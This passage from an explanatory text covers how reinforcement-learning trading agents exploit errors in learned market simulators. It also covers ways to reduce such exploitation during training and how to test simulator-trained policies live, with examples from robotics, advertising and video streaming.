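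### What a learning agent found

Hand-written strategies can only test for weaknesses that someone has already thought of. Coletta and colleagues therefore trained a reinforcement-learning agent to make markets in LOBGAN. The agent observed only the spread and how many shares it held, and chose from 15 ways of placing its orders, such as quoting on both sides or on one side only.

The policy was small enough to draw as a chart of actions, and it combined the naive market maker with the stacked orders. When the spread was wide, the agent quoted on both sides. If it held many shares, it placed a large bid near the best price and an ask further away, which pushed up the value of its holding. If it had sold more shares than it owned, it placed a large ask, which pushed the price down.

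The agent's reward alone would not have shown any of this, since a good market maker could have earned the same amount. The second behaviour is suspicious because it is the opposite of ordinary risk control. A market maker with too many shares usually tries to sell some, but this agent placed its large order on the buy side.

### Repairs and what they cost

Coletta and colleagues trained three new versions of LOBGAN and tested the two fixed strategies on each.

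| Version | Change | Stacked orders | Naive market maker | Realism in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Profit | Profit | Good |
| 1 | More inputs, such as trading volume and price changes over several minutes | About break-even | Loss | Prices slightly more realistic |
| 2 | Version 1 without the imbalance at the best prices | No longer controlled the price | Small loss | Prices moved more than 20% from the market's opening |
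| 3 | Imbalance measured over a random number of price levels, from 1 to 5 | Large loss | Large loss | Better than version 2, but prices still moved about 10% |

The extra inputs in version 1 made the network less dependent on any single input. Version 2 stopped the stacked orders by removing the input they relied on, but that input had also helped keep prices stable, and prices trended strongly without it. In version 3, an agent could no longer be sure which part of the order book the network would respond to.

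All three versions still set prices relative to the best quote, so an agent could still use the strategy of placing one aggressive order. Coletta and colleagues suggest replacing the best quote with a reference price that a single order can't easily move, but they leave the choice of that price to future work. They also propose training the generator alongside agents that attack it. An agent trained from scratch in one of the repaired versions might find weaknesses that neither fixed strategy uses.

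Coletta and colleagues would rather a simulator be too hard than too easy, because strategies rarely do better live than in tests. That is sensible for deciding whether to risk money, but a simulator in which every strategy lost would also pass these tests. Unrealistic price trends may partly explain the losses in version 2. An audit therefore also needs strategies known to work. Coletta and colleagues recommend that firms with records of their own trading check whether their old strategies make about the same profit in the simulator as those strategies made live.

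Robotics provides some evidence for this kind of check. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, made 18 copies of a published simulator of a four-legged robot and trained each a little further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's movements more accurately than the original, one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk properly. A more informative test was to take a policy already known to walk and run it in each simulator. How well it followed its commands there had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well policies newly trained in that simulator walked.

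All of Singh's copies came from one simulator, and a separate physics simulator stood in for the real robot. Singh notes that the known policy might mainly have measured how far each copy had moved from the original. Even so, the result is a reason not to accept a repair just because it improves short-term predictions.

### The LOB-Impact benchmark

In October 2026, Nigmatulin and colleagues applied a much stricter injection test to five newer generators, which all predict the next market message from the previous ones. They tested each generator on five US stocks, giving 25 generator-stock pairs.

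Each test continued from a stretch of real messages. Nigmatulin and colleagues then sent 100 market orders of typical size, with enough generated messages between them that the injected orders made up 10% of all market orders. For AMD shares this took about 40,000 messages. They ran the test with purchases and with sales, 1,024 times each over 20 trading days, and combined the two:

impact = ½ × (price change after buying − price change after selling).

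This removes any drift unrelated to the orders. For example, if the price drifts up by 5 cents whatever happens and the orders move it by 10 cents, it rises by 15 cents after buying and falls by 5 cents after selling. The formula gives ½ × (15 + 5) = 10 cents.

Some of the impact is mechanical, because a large purchase uses up the best asks. To separate this from the network's response, Nigmatulin and colleagues repeated each test with "blind" injections. The simulated exchange still filled the orders, but the network's input contained no trace of them, either in the messages or in its view of the order book. The impact of the visible orders was at least three times that of the blind ones in all 25 pairs, and more than ten times in 16. Most of the impact therefore came from the networks' responses to the orders, which they had learned only through training to predict messages.

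However, impact grew too quickly with the amount traded. It was proportional to that amount raised to a power between 0.63 and 1.21, compared with about 0.5 in the square-root law, and all 25 confidence intervals excluded 0.5. Buying four times as much multiplied the impact by 2.4 to 5.4, instead of roughly doubling it.

The method seems reliable. It found no impact law in a replay, or in any of 500 further tests on data without one. When the researchers added artificial impact with a known exponent, their estimates were slightly too low, so the generators' true exponents may be further from 0.5.

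The table lists the AMD results by how closely each generator's statistics matched the real data, closest first. The amplitude is Y in the square-root law.

| Simulator | Statistical distance from real data | Exponent | Amplitude | Impact after ten times the trading period, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.060 | None found | None found | None found |
| Mamba3 | 0.106 | 0.87 | 7.65 | 116% |
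| Mamba3, longer memory | 0.128 | 0.93 | 8.38 | 136% |
| GDN | 0.139 | 0.90 | 8.57 | 88% |
| S5 | 0.142 | 0.66 | 2.24 | 119% |
| S5, longer memory | 0.171 | 0.79 | 4.00 | 115% |
| Real markets, from earlier studies | | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 50% |

The amplitudes were 4 to 17 times the real value. They reached 50 times the real value on EA shares, the only stock that none of the generators had been trained on.

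The last column comes from a test in which the researchers sent only ten orders and then let the market run. In real markets, price impact fades after trading stops, but in four of the five generators AMD's price kept moving in the same direction. The price fell in the fifth, GDN, but it also drifted down by 127 ticks when the researchers sent no orders, so the fall isn't good evidence of fading. None of the 25 pairs showed credible fading.

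### Why looking real is not enough

For AMD and Microsoft, the two versions of S5 looked least like the real data among the generators but had the exponents and amplitudes closest to real ones. Across the five stocks, the generators that looked more real mostly had exponents further from 0.5. Over all the simulators in the study, including the simpler ones, the rank correlation between statistical likeness and closeness to an exponent of 0.5 was −0.71 for Microsoft but +0.54 for Alphabet, so likeness didn't reliably predict how good a simulator's response was.

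One reason is that the two tests cover different situations. The statistical scores come from 500-message stretches of ordinary trading, while the injected metaorder for AMD lasted about 40,000 messages. A small error in how the generator restores the asks after each purchase hardly affects the statistics, but it can add up across 100 purchases.

Nigmatulin and colleagues think the price rises accumulate and persist because the generator doesn't refill the order book enough after each purchase. In a real market, other traders refill the book, so part of each rise fades before the next purchase. To restore the old price, a generator would need to have access to what it was before the metaorder began. Three of the networks trained on windows of 500 messages and two had windows of 4,000, all far shorter than the test. The longer windows didn't fix the problem, but they were too short to test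 the explanation properly.

LOBGAN's price did fall back after the agent stopped buying. But LOBGAN's test lasted five minutes and involved much heavier trading, so this result doesn't show that the older generator is better.

Nigmatulin and colleagues did not train any agents, so the harm to policies is an inference. An agent that has to buy a large number of shares would learn that trading is far more expensive than it really is, and might trade too slowly. An agent rewarded for the current value of its holdings could instead learn to buy more to raise the price, since the increase doesn't fade. The study also covered only one trading rate and one month, and it used only market orders, so it would not have detected LOBGAN's weakness to limit orders.

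### Telling an opportunity from an exploit

If a test finds a profitable strategy, the profit could still be real. Economists have a precise definition of one kind of suspicious profit, called dynamic arbitrage. Let vₜ be the number of shares bought at step t, with sales counted as negative, and X the final cash. A strategy is a dynamic arbitrage if

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T = 0 and E[X] > 0,

so that it ends with the shares it started with and makes money on average purely through its effect on prices.

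A developer can accidentally make such a profit possible by choosing a plausible rule for market impact. Suppose a share costs $100, and each order permanently moves the price and fills halfway between the old and new prices. An agent buys 100 shares four times, then sells all 400 at once. Each purchase raises the price by 1 cent, so the shares cost $40,008 in total and the price reaches $100.04.

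| Impact of the 400-share sale | Price after the sale ($) | Money received ($) | Profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents (in proportion to size) | 100.00 | 40,008 | 0 |
| 2 cents (square root of size) | 100.02 | 40,012 | 4 |

If a simulator applies the more realistic-looking square-root rule to each order separately and makes the price impact permanent, the agent can profit by buying in small pieces and selling in one large order. In real markets, the rule describes the impact of whole metaorders (large orders split into smaller trades), and that impact partly fades.

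In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested whether an agent could learn such a strategy in a simulated market of this kind. After 500 training episodes, the agent bought for 20 steps and sold everything on the last. However, part of the reward function favoured buying, which weakens the evidence that the agent discovered the strategy. When the researchers reversed the sign of that part, the agent sold first instead.

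Their tests also show that noise can hide an exploit. The learned strategy was profitable at a moderate level of random price changes, but at a level based on Microsoft shares it showed no statistically significant profit in 1,000 test runs. A strategy that the researchers had calculated from the market's exact rules also showed no significant profit at that level, although they knew its expected profit was positive. An auditor who finds no significant profit should therefore repeat the test with smaller random price changes, or compare paired runs.

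A mathematical proof can sometimes show, before any training, whether a simulator allows a particular exploit. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) proves that no round trip in its market model can make a profit from trading costs and impact alone. A learned generator rarely has rules simple enough for such a proof, so a developer usually has to look for the source of an agent's profit by experiment.

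A developer can test whether a policy's profit depends on the generator's response to its orders by running the policy with those orders visible to the generator, and again with them hidden. If the policy earns $100 a day when the orders are visible and loses $20 a day when they are hidden, the response is worth $120 a day, and the developer needs evidence that live traders would respond in the same way. If the policy earns $100 a day in both cases, the profit doesn't come from the response, although the simulator could still be wrong about fees, delays or the queue.

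Checking who loses the money also helps identify exploits. The buyers in LOBGAN paid the agent's higher prices every time it repeated the same trick. Live traders could adapt, so a profit that never shrinks with repetition is hard to believe.

A policy that relies on unusual situations is also more suspect. In another of Singh's experiments, the robot policies that failed had trained in simulated states 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the states of the known walking policy. But distance from the data can't prove that a strategy is an exploit, because a new strategy that works would also produce situations missing from the data.

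Testing the policy in several simulators can help separate real profits from exploits of simulator errors. Coletta and colleagues recommend training generators with different inputs and checking the spread of results or the worst result. A profit that appears in only one generator probably comes from an error in that generator. Even a profit that appears in all of them might come from a mistake they share, such as setting every price relative to the best quote.

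Some strategies that these tests flag as exploits would work in a live market but be illegal there. Spoofing, for example, is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places orders to mislead others, with no intention of trading. Coletta and colleagues argue that their strategies were not manipulation, because the orders had a reasonable chance of filling and the agent never cancelled them just to avoid a trade. A learning agent won't necessarily meet these conditions unless the developer enforces them. If it learns to profit by moving the price, the developer needs to check that the strategy is legal before testing it live.

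## Reducing exploitation during training

Repairing a simulator removes only the known errors. A developer can also change how the agent trains, so that it gains less reward from exploiting the remaining errors. Every such change has drawbacks and misses some exploits.

### An exploit that one model in five allows

Suppose a developer trains five models of the same market. One has an error that causes it to assign an exploit a value of 10 points, while the other four correctly assign it 0. All five assign a sound policy 1.5. The exploit's values have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of √((8² + 4 × 2²)/5) = 4. Whether the exploit or the sound policy is chosen depends on how the developer combines the five values.

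| Rule | Exploit | Sound policy | Choice | Training method that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 | Exploit | Randomising settings, or using several simulators |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 0 | 1.5 | Sound policy | Penalising uncertainty |
| Lowest value | 0 | 1.5 | Sound policy | Training against an adversary |

If four of the five models share the error, the mean rises to 8 and the standard deviation is still 4, so the penalised value is 6. The agent then rejects the exploit only under the rule that uses the lowest value. If all five models share the error, the standard deviation is zero, so there is no penalty and the exploit is worth 10 under every rule.

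### Randomising the simulator's settings

Domain randomisation draws new simulator settings ξ for each training episode from a distribution p, and trains the policy to maximise its average score:

E[J_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn from p.

A trading simulator might vary the strength of market impact or, as in the CALF experiments, the network delay. An exploit that needs one particular setting then earns less on average, though it can still be the best strategy if it earns enough when it works. Exploiting a bug present at every setting, such as a wrong rule for filling orders, remains as profitable as before.

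In tests on real robots, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera's position and the table's height helped more than varying the lighting or background, and varying everything together helped most.

Randomising simulator settings over a wide range can also make the policy worse. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared randomisation with measurement, using a second simulator as the "real" system. The agent had to control a pendulum with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, but the developer's initial guess for both was 1.0. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

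| Training | Score in the target system |
|---|---|
| Initial guess only | −771 |
| Up to 50% either side of the initial guess | −764 |
| Full plausible range, including the true values | −749 |
| Estimate from 10 measured runs, no randomisation | −344 |

Once the developer had any measurements, randomising by 50% around the estimate lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. A single policy had to cover the whole range, and it was mediocre throughout. Some of the loss may have come from too little training, since a wider range is harder to learn.

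This test favoured measurement because the two simulators used the same equations and differed only in mass and length. Adjusting these values would not correct for a missing source of friction, and Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful in such cases. Randomisation also helped when the initial guess was much further from the truth and there were no measurements.

Market impact is a better candidate for randomisation than a trading firm's fees and network delays, which the firm can measure directly. Impact is harder to measure, and the estimates of its amplitude Y described earlier ranged from 0.34 to 0.84. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a compromise in which the developer fits the distribution p to recorded data instead of guessing its range.

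Randomisation doesn't always visibly reduce accuracy under normal conditions. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to use software tools, replacing its clean training examples with ones containing typing errors, duplicate tools or misleading descriptions. Compared with the same model trained on clean examples, it closed about 27% of the accuracy gap caused by misleading descriptions and about 27% of the gap caused by failures such as timeouts, which were absent from its training. Its accuracy on clean requests was 64.3%, against 63.8% for the model trained on clean examples. Both figures have a margin of error of 6.5 points, so the test could have missed a loss of a few points.

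### Training in several simulators

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot's policy in three physics simulators at once, since changing a single simulator's settings leaves its basic design the same. They then tested the policy in a fourth simulator, MuJoCo, on 14 movements.

| Training simulators | Success rate in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
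| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

Lei and colleagues emphasise that using all three simulators gained 52.8 percentage points over IsaacSim alone, but the gain over the best single simulator was only 6.4 points. A developer who didn't know which simulator was best would still benefit from using all three, since a bad choice greatly reduced performance. IsaacSim and Genesis together did far worse than IsaacGym alone, so using more simulators doesn't guarantee a better result.

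A smaller test compared this method with randomisation on one movement. In MuJoCo, the success rate was 10% for policies trained in a single simulator with randomised settings, 10% for training in two simulators, and 100% for the policy trained in all three. The policies also worked on a physical robot, but Lei and colleagues do not report comparing them there with policies trained in one simulator.

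They also prove that a mixture of simulators has a smaller worst-case gap than any one of them. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than every individual simulator, and that the developer uses the best mixture. Suppose a price really rises with probability 0.5, and two simulators use 0.4 and 0.6. An equal mixture gives the correct 0.5. If the simulators use 0.5 and 0.7 instead, an equal mixture gives 0.6, which is worse than the first simulator alone.

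The extra computing time was modest when the simulators ran in parallel. Each training step took 5.0 seconds with all three, compared with 4.7 for the slowest alone and 2.1 for IsaacGym. Building the simulators is likely to be the larger burden, especially for markets, where they need to differ in more than their settings. The repaired versions of LOBGAN had different inputs but all set prices relative to the best quote, so agents trained across them would still be able to use that exploit.

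### Penalising uncertainty

A developer can train several copies of a learned simulator from different random starting points and lower the reward wherever their predictions disagree. The agent then trains on

r − λu,

where r is the predicted reward, u measures the disagreement and λ sets how strongly it counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines u as the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean prediction. The five-model example used the standard deviation instead, with λ = 0.5. Any λ above 0.125 would have been enough to reject the exploit there.

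*Permutation Equivariant Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, to test an agent trained this way. The agent sets an advertiser's bids every half hour. The team trained several models to predict bidding results, penalised disagreement between the models about the reward, and used the lowest value among the predicted next states. The agent learned from both real records and simulated data. The team compared it with three other agents in separate live tests, each covering 3,000 advertisers over ten days. The table shows how much more advertising value their agent won.

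| Compared with an agent trained | Gain in value won | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| In a simple hand-built simulator | 7.2% | +0.9% |
| Directly on records, without a simulator | 4.4% | +0.5% |
| In a learned simulator without the penalty | 3.9% | −1.6% |

The last comparison is the most relevant, but the two agents' simulators also used different network designs, so the penalty may explain only part of the gain. Mou and colleagues isolated the penalty in an offline test, where the score rose from 0.45 with λ = 0 to 0.65 with λ = 1 and 0.88 with λ = 3.

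The penalty works only if disagreement is higher where the models are wrong. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error when actions came from a policy suited to the task, but only 0.027 when actions were random. This is a serious weakness, since a learning agent is likely to try actions unlike those in the training data.

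*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested five models of a four-legged robot. Their disagreement was higher where their errors were larger, but it understated the size of the errors even one step ahead. The models shared most of one network, so their disagreement could not reflect information that the shared part had lost. The study did not train a policy, so it doesn't show how much this underestimate would affect one. The result suggests that a developer can't work out the right λ from disagreement alone.

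Separate networks can share errors too if they learn from the same records. Five networks trained on anonymous orders, for example, would probably all treat the agent's single purchase as part of a large order, the mistake described earlier. Mou and colleagues assumed in every model that rival advertisers kept their policies fixed. If rivals adapted to the new agent, the models' predictions could all be wrong without differing from one another.

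Using several models doesn't by itself make an agent careful. In a navigation task in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), agents that planned with several models collided in 38% of episodes, compared with 12% for agents that used a single model with a memory of earlier observations.

### Training against an adversary

An adversary is a second learning agent that chooses the simulator's settings to make the first one lose. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) applied this to a simple market model. The market maker chose its bid and ask prices. The adversary controlled the price trend, how often orders arrived, and how quickly the chance of a trade fell as the market maker's prices became less attractive. The adversary could see how many shares the market maker held, and its reward was the negative of the market maker's reward.

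When the adversary controlled the trend, it learned to push the price down when the market maker held shares and up when the market maker owed shares. The market maker responded by keeping its position small. The table shows results in a market with the original fixed settings.

| Training | Average final wealth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 67.0 | 12.0 |
| Random settings | 66.7 | 11.8 |
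| Adversary controls order arrivals only | 66.9 | 13.1 |
| Adversary controls the trend only | 65.5 | 6.9 |
| Adversary controls all three settings | 65.1 | 6.7 |
| Fixed settings, small penalty for holding shares | 66.1 | 7.4 |

The full adversary cut average wealth by 3% and its standard deviation by 44%. An adversary that controlled only order arrivals gave no benefit, because it reduced trading without giving the market maker a reason to hold fewer shares. A small penalty for holding shares (last row) achieved most of the full adversary's reduction in risk, with a smaller loss of wealth and no second agent to train.

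Training against an adversary had no clear advantage over training with random settings in a richer simulator. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, added market impact and bursts of orders, and tested the policies in 19 simulated markets. Agents trained against an adversary like Spooner and Savani's had a better average result in the worst tenth of runs than agents trained with random settings in nine markets, and a worse one in ten. Yang and Xu suggest that the adversary concentrated on a few bad conditions, while random settings gave more even practice.

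Yang and Xu's own method beat random settings in 18 of the 19 markets. But it also gave the market maker a network with memory, in addition to letting the adversary control more settings, so the improvement could have come from the memory. All the agents may also have needed more training, which could change the ranking. In the standard market, Yang and Xu's best agent ended with an average of 27, while Spooner and Savani's agents reached 65 to 67 with what appear to be the same settings.

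An adversary can protect the agent only against the kinds of changes that the developer lets it make. For example, an adversary that can change only the price trend would not reveal a fault in the rule for filling orders. But if the adversary has enough control to make every trade lose money, the agent will learn not to trade.

### Keeping the policy near recorded behaviour

A simulator trained on records is usually more reliable for actions like those in the records. A developer can therefore limit how far the policy departs from the recorded actions, as Cornelisse and colleagues did with driving. The simplest limit blocks certain actions, such as any order larger than the largest one recorded. Liu and colleagues call this kind of filter "action shielding".

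Virtual Taobao, a simulator of the shopping site's customers, is an early example that included a live test. Shi, Yu and colleagues (*Virtual-Taobao*, 2018) built it from about 400 million records to train the site's search engine. They first trained a network to generate customers and their search requests. They then trained a customer policy and a search-engine policy together against a discriminator, much as Coletta, Moulin and colleagues trained LOBGAN. They trained both policies so that the simulated customers would respond realistically to a new search engine as well as the old one.

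The search engine's action a was a list of numbers that determined how it ranked products. Shi and colleagues found that a powerful learning algorithm could do well in the simulator and badly on the real site. They didn't have the old search engine's policy to compare with, but they knew that most recorded actions were small. They therefore reduced the reward r for large actions:

r′ = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0)).

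Here ‖a‖ is the size of the action, μ = 0.01 is the size above which the penalty starts, and ρ = 1 sets the penalty's strength. An action of size 0.51 that leads to a purchase gets a reward of 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 instead of 1.

On the real site, the policy trained with this limit always sold more goods, with a greater total value, than the policy trained without it. Shi and colleagues also compared the policy trained with the limit with two trained directly on the records. Customers bought something on 10.1% of its result pages, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the other two, and revenue rose by more than 2%. Because this second comparison tests the whole system, only the first is direct evidence for the limit.

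A limit on action size does not prevent small actions unlike anything in the records. It also would not address an objection in *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), that the search engine's actions in Virtual Taobao had no effect on what the user did in the next round.

Another approach, conservative Q-learning, applies a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how Meta used it to train an advertising agent from past bids. Meta tried several penalty strengths in a simulator, and only one gave stable training and a large enough improvement to launch. In two live tests of about 50 billion advert displays each, the agent improved performance by 0.17% and 0.16%, with both confidence intervals above zero. The gain was small partly because the existing system was already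 good.

An exploit made up of ordinary actions can get past all of these limits. For example, the stacked orders that raised LOBGAN's price were for 200 and 20 shares, and a limit on order size would probably have allowed both.

### Mixing in live experience

Live experience can correct an error that every model shares, and simulated data can supplement it when it is scarce. *Physical AI* (2026) reports an experiment on six real tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid robot, where training on both real demonstrations and simulated data raised the average success rate from 45% to 83%. The gain doesn't show how much the real data corrected simulator errors.

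Mixing the two kinds of data may not be enough to remove an exploit. Suppose all five models assign an exploit a value of 10, its live value is 0, and the agent averages over all its samples. If half the samples of the exploit are live, its estimated value is 5, still above the sound policy's 1.5. More than 85% of them would have to be live for the agent to choose the sound policy.

It is therefore better to give simulated data less influence where it conflicts with live data. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) describes a family of methods called H2O that lower the estimated value of simulated states where the simulator differs from real samples, and give more weight to simulated samples that resemble real ones. Another method, model-based policy optimisation, starts short simulated runs from recorded real states,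 so errors have less time to build up.

In trading, the main obstacle to using live data is its cost. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists fees, trades at worse prices than expected and losses from the agent's mistakes, and notes that live training is much slower than training in a simulator. Live data also can't correct an exploit that the agent hasn't tried live. For example, a small live trial may miss an error that appears only with large orders.

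### How much caution costs

A common objection to these methods is that they make the agent avoid good strategies along with exploits. In the five-model example, if the one model that values the unusual strategy at 10 is right, the penalty would make the agent give up 8.5 points.

The loss appears to vary widely. In a busy market with falling prices, Yang and Xu's agents earned 14% less on average after training against the original adversary than after training with random settings. In a much harsher market, they earned 43% more. In Mou and colleagues' offline test, raising λ from its best value of 3 to 5 lowered the score by only 0.5%, so too much caution reduced the score far less than no caution did.

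Mou and colleagues' live results also suggest that staying very close to the records can reduce the value an agent wins. Their agent's behaviour was about 16% further from the recorded data than that of the agent trained only on records, and it won 4.4% more value. The two training methods differed in other ways, so the extra distance may not explain the whole gain.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proposes replacing the penalty with a Bayesian approach. A Bayesian agent treats each model as a possible description of the real system and learns from experience which one fits. If the agent in the five-model example has ten rounds, the sound policy earns 15 in total. If the agent instead tries the unusual strategy once and continues only if it works, it earns 100 if the odd model is right and 13.5 if it is wrong, so it loses at most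 1.5 by testing the strategy.

This works well when a failed attempt does little harm and its result is clear. In a market, one bad trade can lose much more than 1.5 points, and ordinary price changes can hide whether a strategy worked. The agent also needs at least one model that is accurate for the strategy. If all five models assign an exploit a value of 10, live results of 0 will contradict them all, and the agent will have no accurate model to switch to.

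## Comparing simulated and live performance

Only live results can show how much of an agent's simulated performance carries over to the real system. Live tests are slow and can be expensive, so developers usually run cheaper tests first. Researchers have published live results for simulator-trained policies in video streaming, advertising auctions and computer networks. In trading, a test described as using the "real market" may actually use recorded data.

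### Five tests, from safest to riskiest

A developer can run these tests in order, and return to the simulator whenever the policy fails one.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second simulator, not used in training | Rewards that depend on one simulator's error | Errors that both simulators share |
| Emulation | Slow computing, missing software, wrong timing | Real competitors and unexpected conditions |
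| Running beside the live system without acting | Late data, unfamiliar inputs, strange choices | Every reaction to the agent's actions |
| A small randomised live trial | The average effect on a small scale | Effects of size, rare events, rivals that adapt slowly |
| Gradual expansion with stopping rules | Effects of size, and some adaptation by rivals | Rare events and later changes |

Suppose a policy earns $100 a day in the simulator it was trained in, but loses $10 a day in a second simulator that uses a different rule for filling orders. The error may be in the second simulator, so the developer should check both rules against real trades before rejecting the policy.

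In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) used emulation to test Aurora, a controller they had trained in a simple simulator. Aurora had trained on links carrying 1.2 to 6 megabits a second, yet it used nearly all the capacity of links carrying up to 128. But it did poorly on links with a latency of 1 millisecond (ms), well below its training range of 50 to 500 ms. The emulator processed real packets, which added about 1 ms of noise that the simulator had left out.

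One of Aurora's inputs is the current latency divided by the lowest latency so far. An extra 1 ms raises this ratio from 1 to 1.02 on a 50 ms link but to 2 on a 1 ms link, where it probably looks like heavy congestion. Each of these tests had a single sender, so they didn't cover competition.

In the next test, the policy receives live data and the developer records its choices without carrying them out. If the policy sent 40 orders an hour in the simulator but would send 400 on live data, its live inputs probably differ from the simulated ones. The test can't show how other traders would react to the policy's orders, because the exchange never receives them. To score the policy, the developer must also guess which orders would have filled, which reintroduces the errors of replay.

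A randomised trial assigns customers, connections or trading days by chance to the new policy or the old one, so changes that affect everybody affect both groups alike. In a competitive system, however, the groups can affect each other. Suppose two groups of advertisers each win 50 of 100 slots. One group then adopts a new policy and wins 55, leaving 45 for the other, so the trial shows a 22% advantage. If all the advertisers adopt the policy, each group may win 50 again.

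A small trial can also miss losses that appear only at full size, as in the hypothetical trade in the first section, so each increase in size is a new test.

### Why live tests take so long

Suppose a policy really gains $1 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $10. After n independent days, the standard error of its average gain is 10/√n dollars. For $1 to equal three standard errors,

1 = 3 × 10/√n, so n = 30² = 900 days.

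At about 250 trading days a year, that is more than three and a half years. Even then, the measured average has only a 50% chance of reaching three standard errors, because random variation is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

Comparing two policies on the same days can be quicker, since much of the variation affects both. If the new policy earns $1 a day more than the old one and their daily results have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is

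10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ $4.47,

and the trial needs 180 days. If the results are unrelated, it needs 1,800.

A live trial can detect large simulator errors much sooner than it can confirm small profits. If the simulator predicted $5 a day and the policy really earns $1, the $4 difference takes 57 days to reach three standard errors. If the policy loses $10 a day, the loss reaches three standard errors in nine days, so a live trial can expose a costly exploit within weeks.

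### Stopping rules

A loss limit ends the trial when total losses reach a fixed amount. A limit that is too low will often stop a good policy. With a limit of $100, the policy that gains $1 a day has roughly a 1 in 8 chance of being stopped at some point through bad luck. With a limit of $300, the chance is about 1 in 400, but a policy that loses $10 a day takes about 30 days to reach the limit instead of 10.

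The limit also has to suit the size of the trial. If the developer doubles every trade but keeps the $100 limit, the chance that the limit stops the good policy rises to about one in three.

Deciding when to expand has a similar problem, because frequent checks make it more likely that a policy will appear to succeed by chance. If a policy makes no difference and the developer tests it ten times during the trial at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. The developer can avoid this by fixing the number of checks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each one.

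### Finding the cause of a gap

A live score lower than the simulated one doesn't show what went wrong. A developer can learn more by rerunning the simulator with data from the trial period and running the same tests on the existing policy. The daily profits below are invented.

| Test | New policy ($) | Existing policy ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with old data | 10 | 5 |
| Simulator with data from the trial period | 9 | 4.50 |
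| Live trial | 2 | 4 |

Changed conditions explain $1 of the $8 gap between the new policy's simulated and live profit. The other $7 comes from simulator errors, which account for only $0.50 of the existing policy's gap. Since the simulator also ranks the policies in the wrong order, the new policy is probably exploiting those errors. To confirm this, the developer has to find the simulated response that produces the extra profit and show that the live system doesn't respond that way. If both policies had lost about the same amount and kept their order, an ordinary loss of performance would be the better explanation.

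The data from the trial period should come from the group without the new policy. Data from the group with the policy may already include rivals' reactions to the agent, and the developer could then mistake the simulator's failure to model those reactions for a change in conditions.

### Video streaming

A video player downloads a programme in short pieces and chooses the picture quality of each. If the quality is too high for the connection, playback stalls while the next piece arrives. The player shares the network with other users, and its recent download speeds only roughly predict the next one.

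Puffer, a free television site run by Stanford University researchers, compared five methods of making this choice. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports the results from about eight months in 2019. The site randomly assigned a method to each visit without telling the viewer. The main analysis covers 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing. In the table, picture quality measures how closely the compressed picture matches the original.

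| Method | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Network trained on Puffer's data predicts download times, then a standard planner chooses | 0.13% | 16.64 |
| MPC-HM | Planner with a simple speed forecast | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| BBA | Rule based on how much video is already downloaded | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 |
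| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 |

The Pensieve paper reported gains of 12–25% over earlier methods. On Puffer, Pensieve had worse picture quality than the simple rule, BBA, and its lower stalling rate could have been due to chance. Because only 4% of streams stalled, the margins of error on the stalling rates were between ±13% and ±21%, even with at least 2.5 years of viewing per method.

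Pensieve's disappointing result comes partly from the choice of measure. It was trained to maximise the amount of data per second of video, which doesn't always give a better picture. In an earlier version of *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) found that it came second on data per second. Its lower picture quality is therefore not in itself a sim-to-real gap.

The earlier version also describes a more direct comparison. The team tested the methods on an emulated network that replayed more than 15 hours of recorded broadband speeds with a fixed 40 ms delay. In emulation, Pensieve stalled the least and MPC-HM had the best picture quality, while Fugu led on neither measure. The team also trained a version of Fugu's prediction network in the emulator. On the live site, this version did far worse than the Fugu trained on live data, and worse than every other method. Both versions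 used the same planner, so the training data caused the difference.

This failure came from bad predictions on connections unlike those in Fugu's training, not from an exploit. Fugu's network learns only to predict download times and receives no reward, so its training did not reinforce exploiting errors in the emulator.

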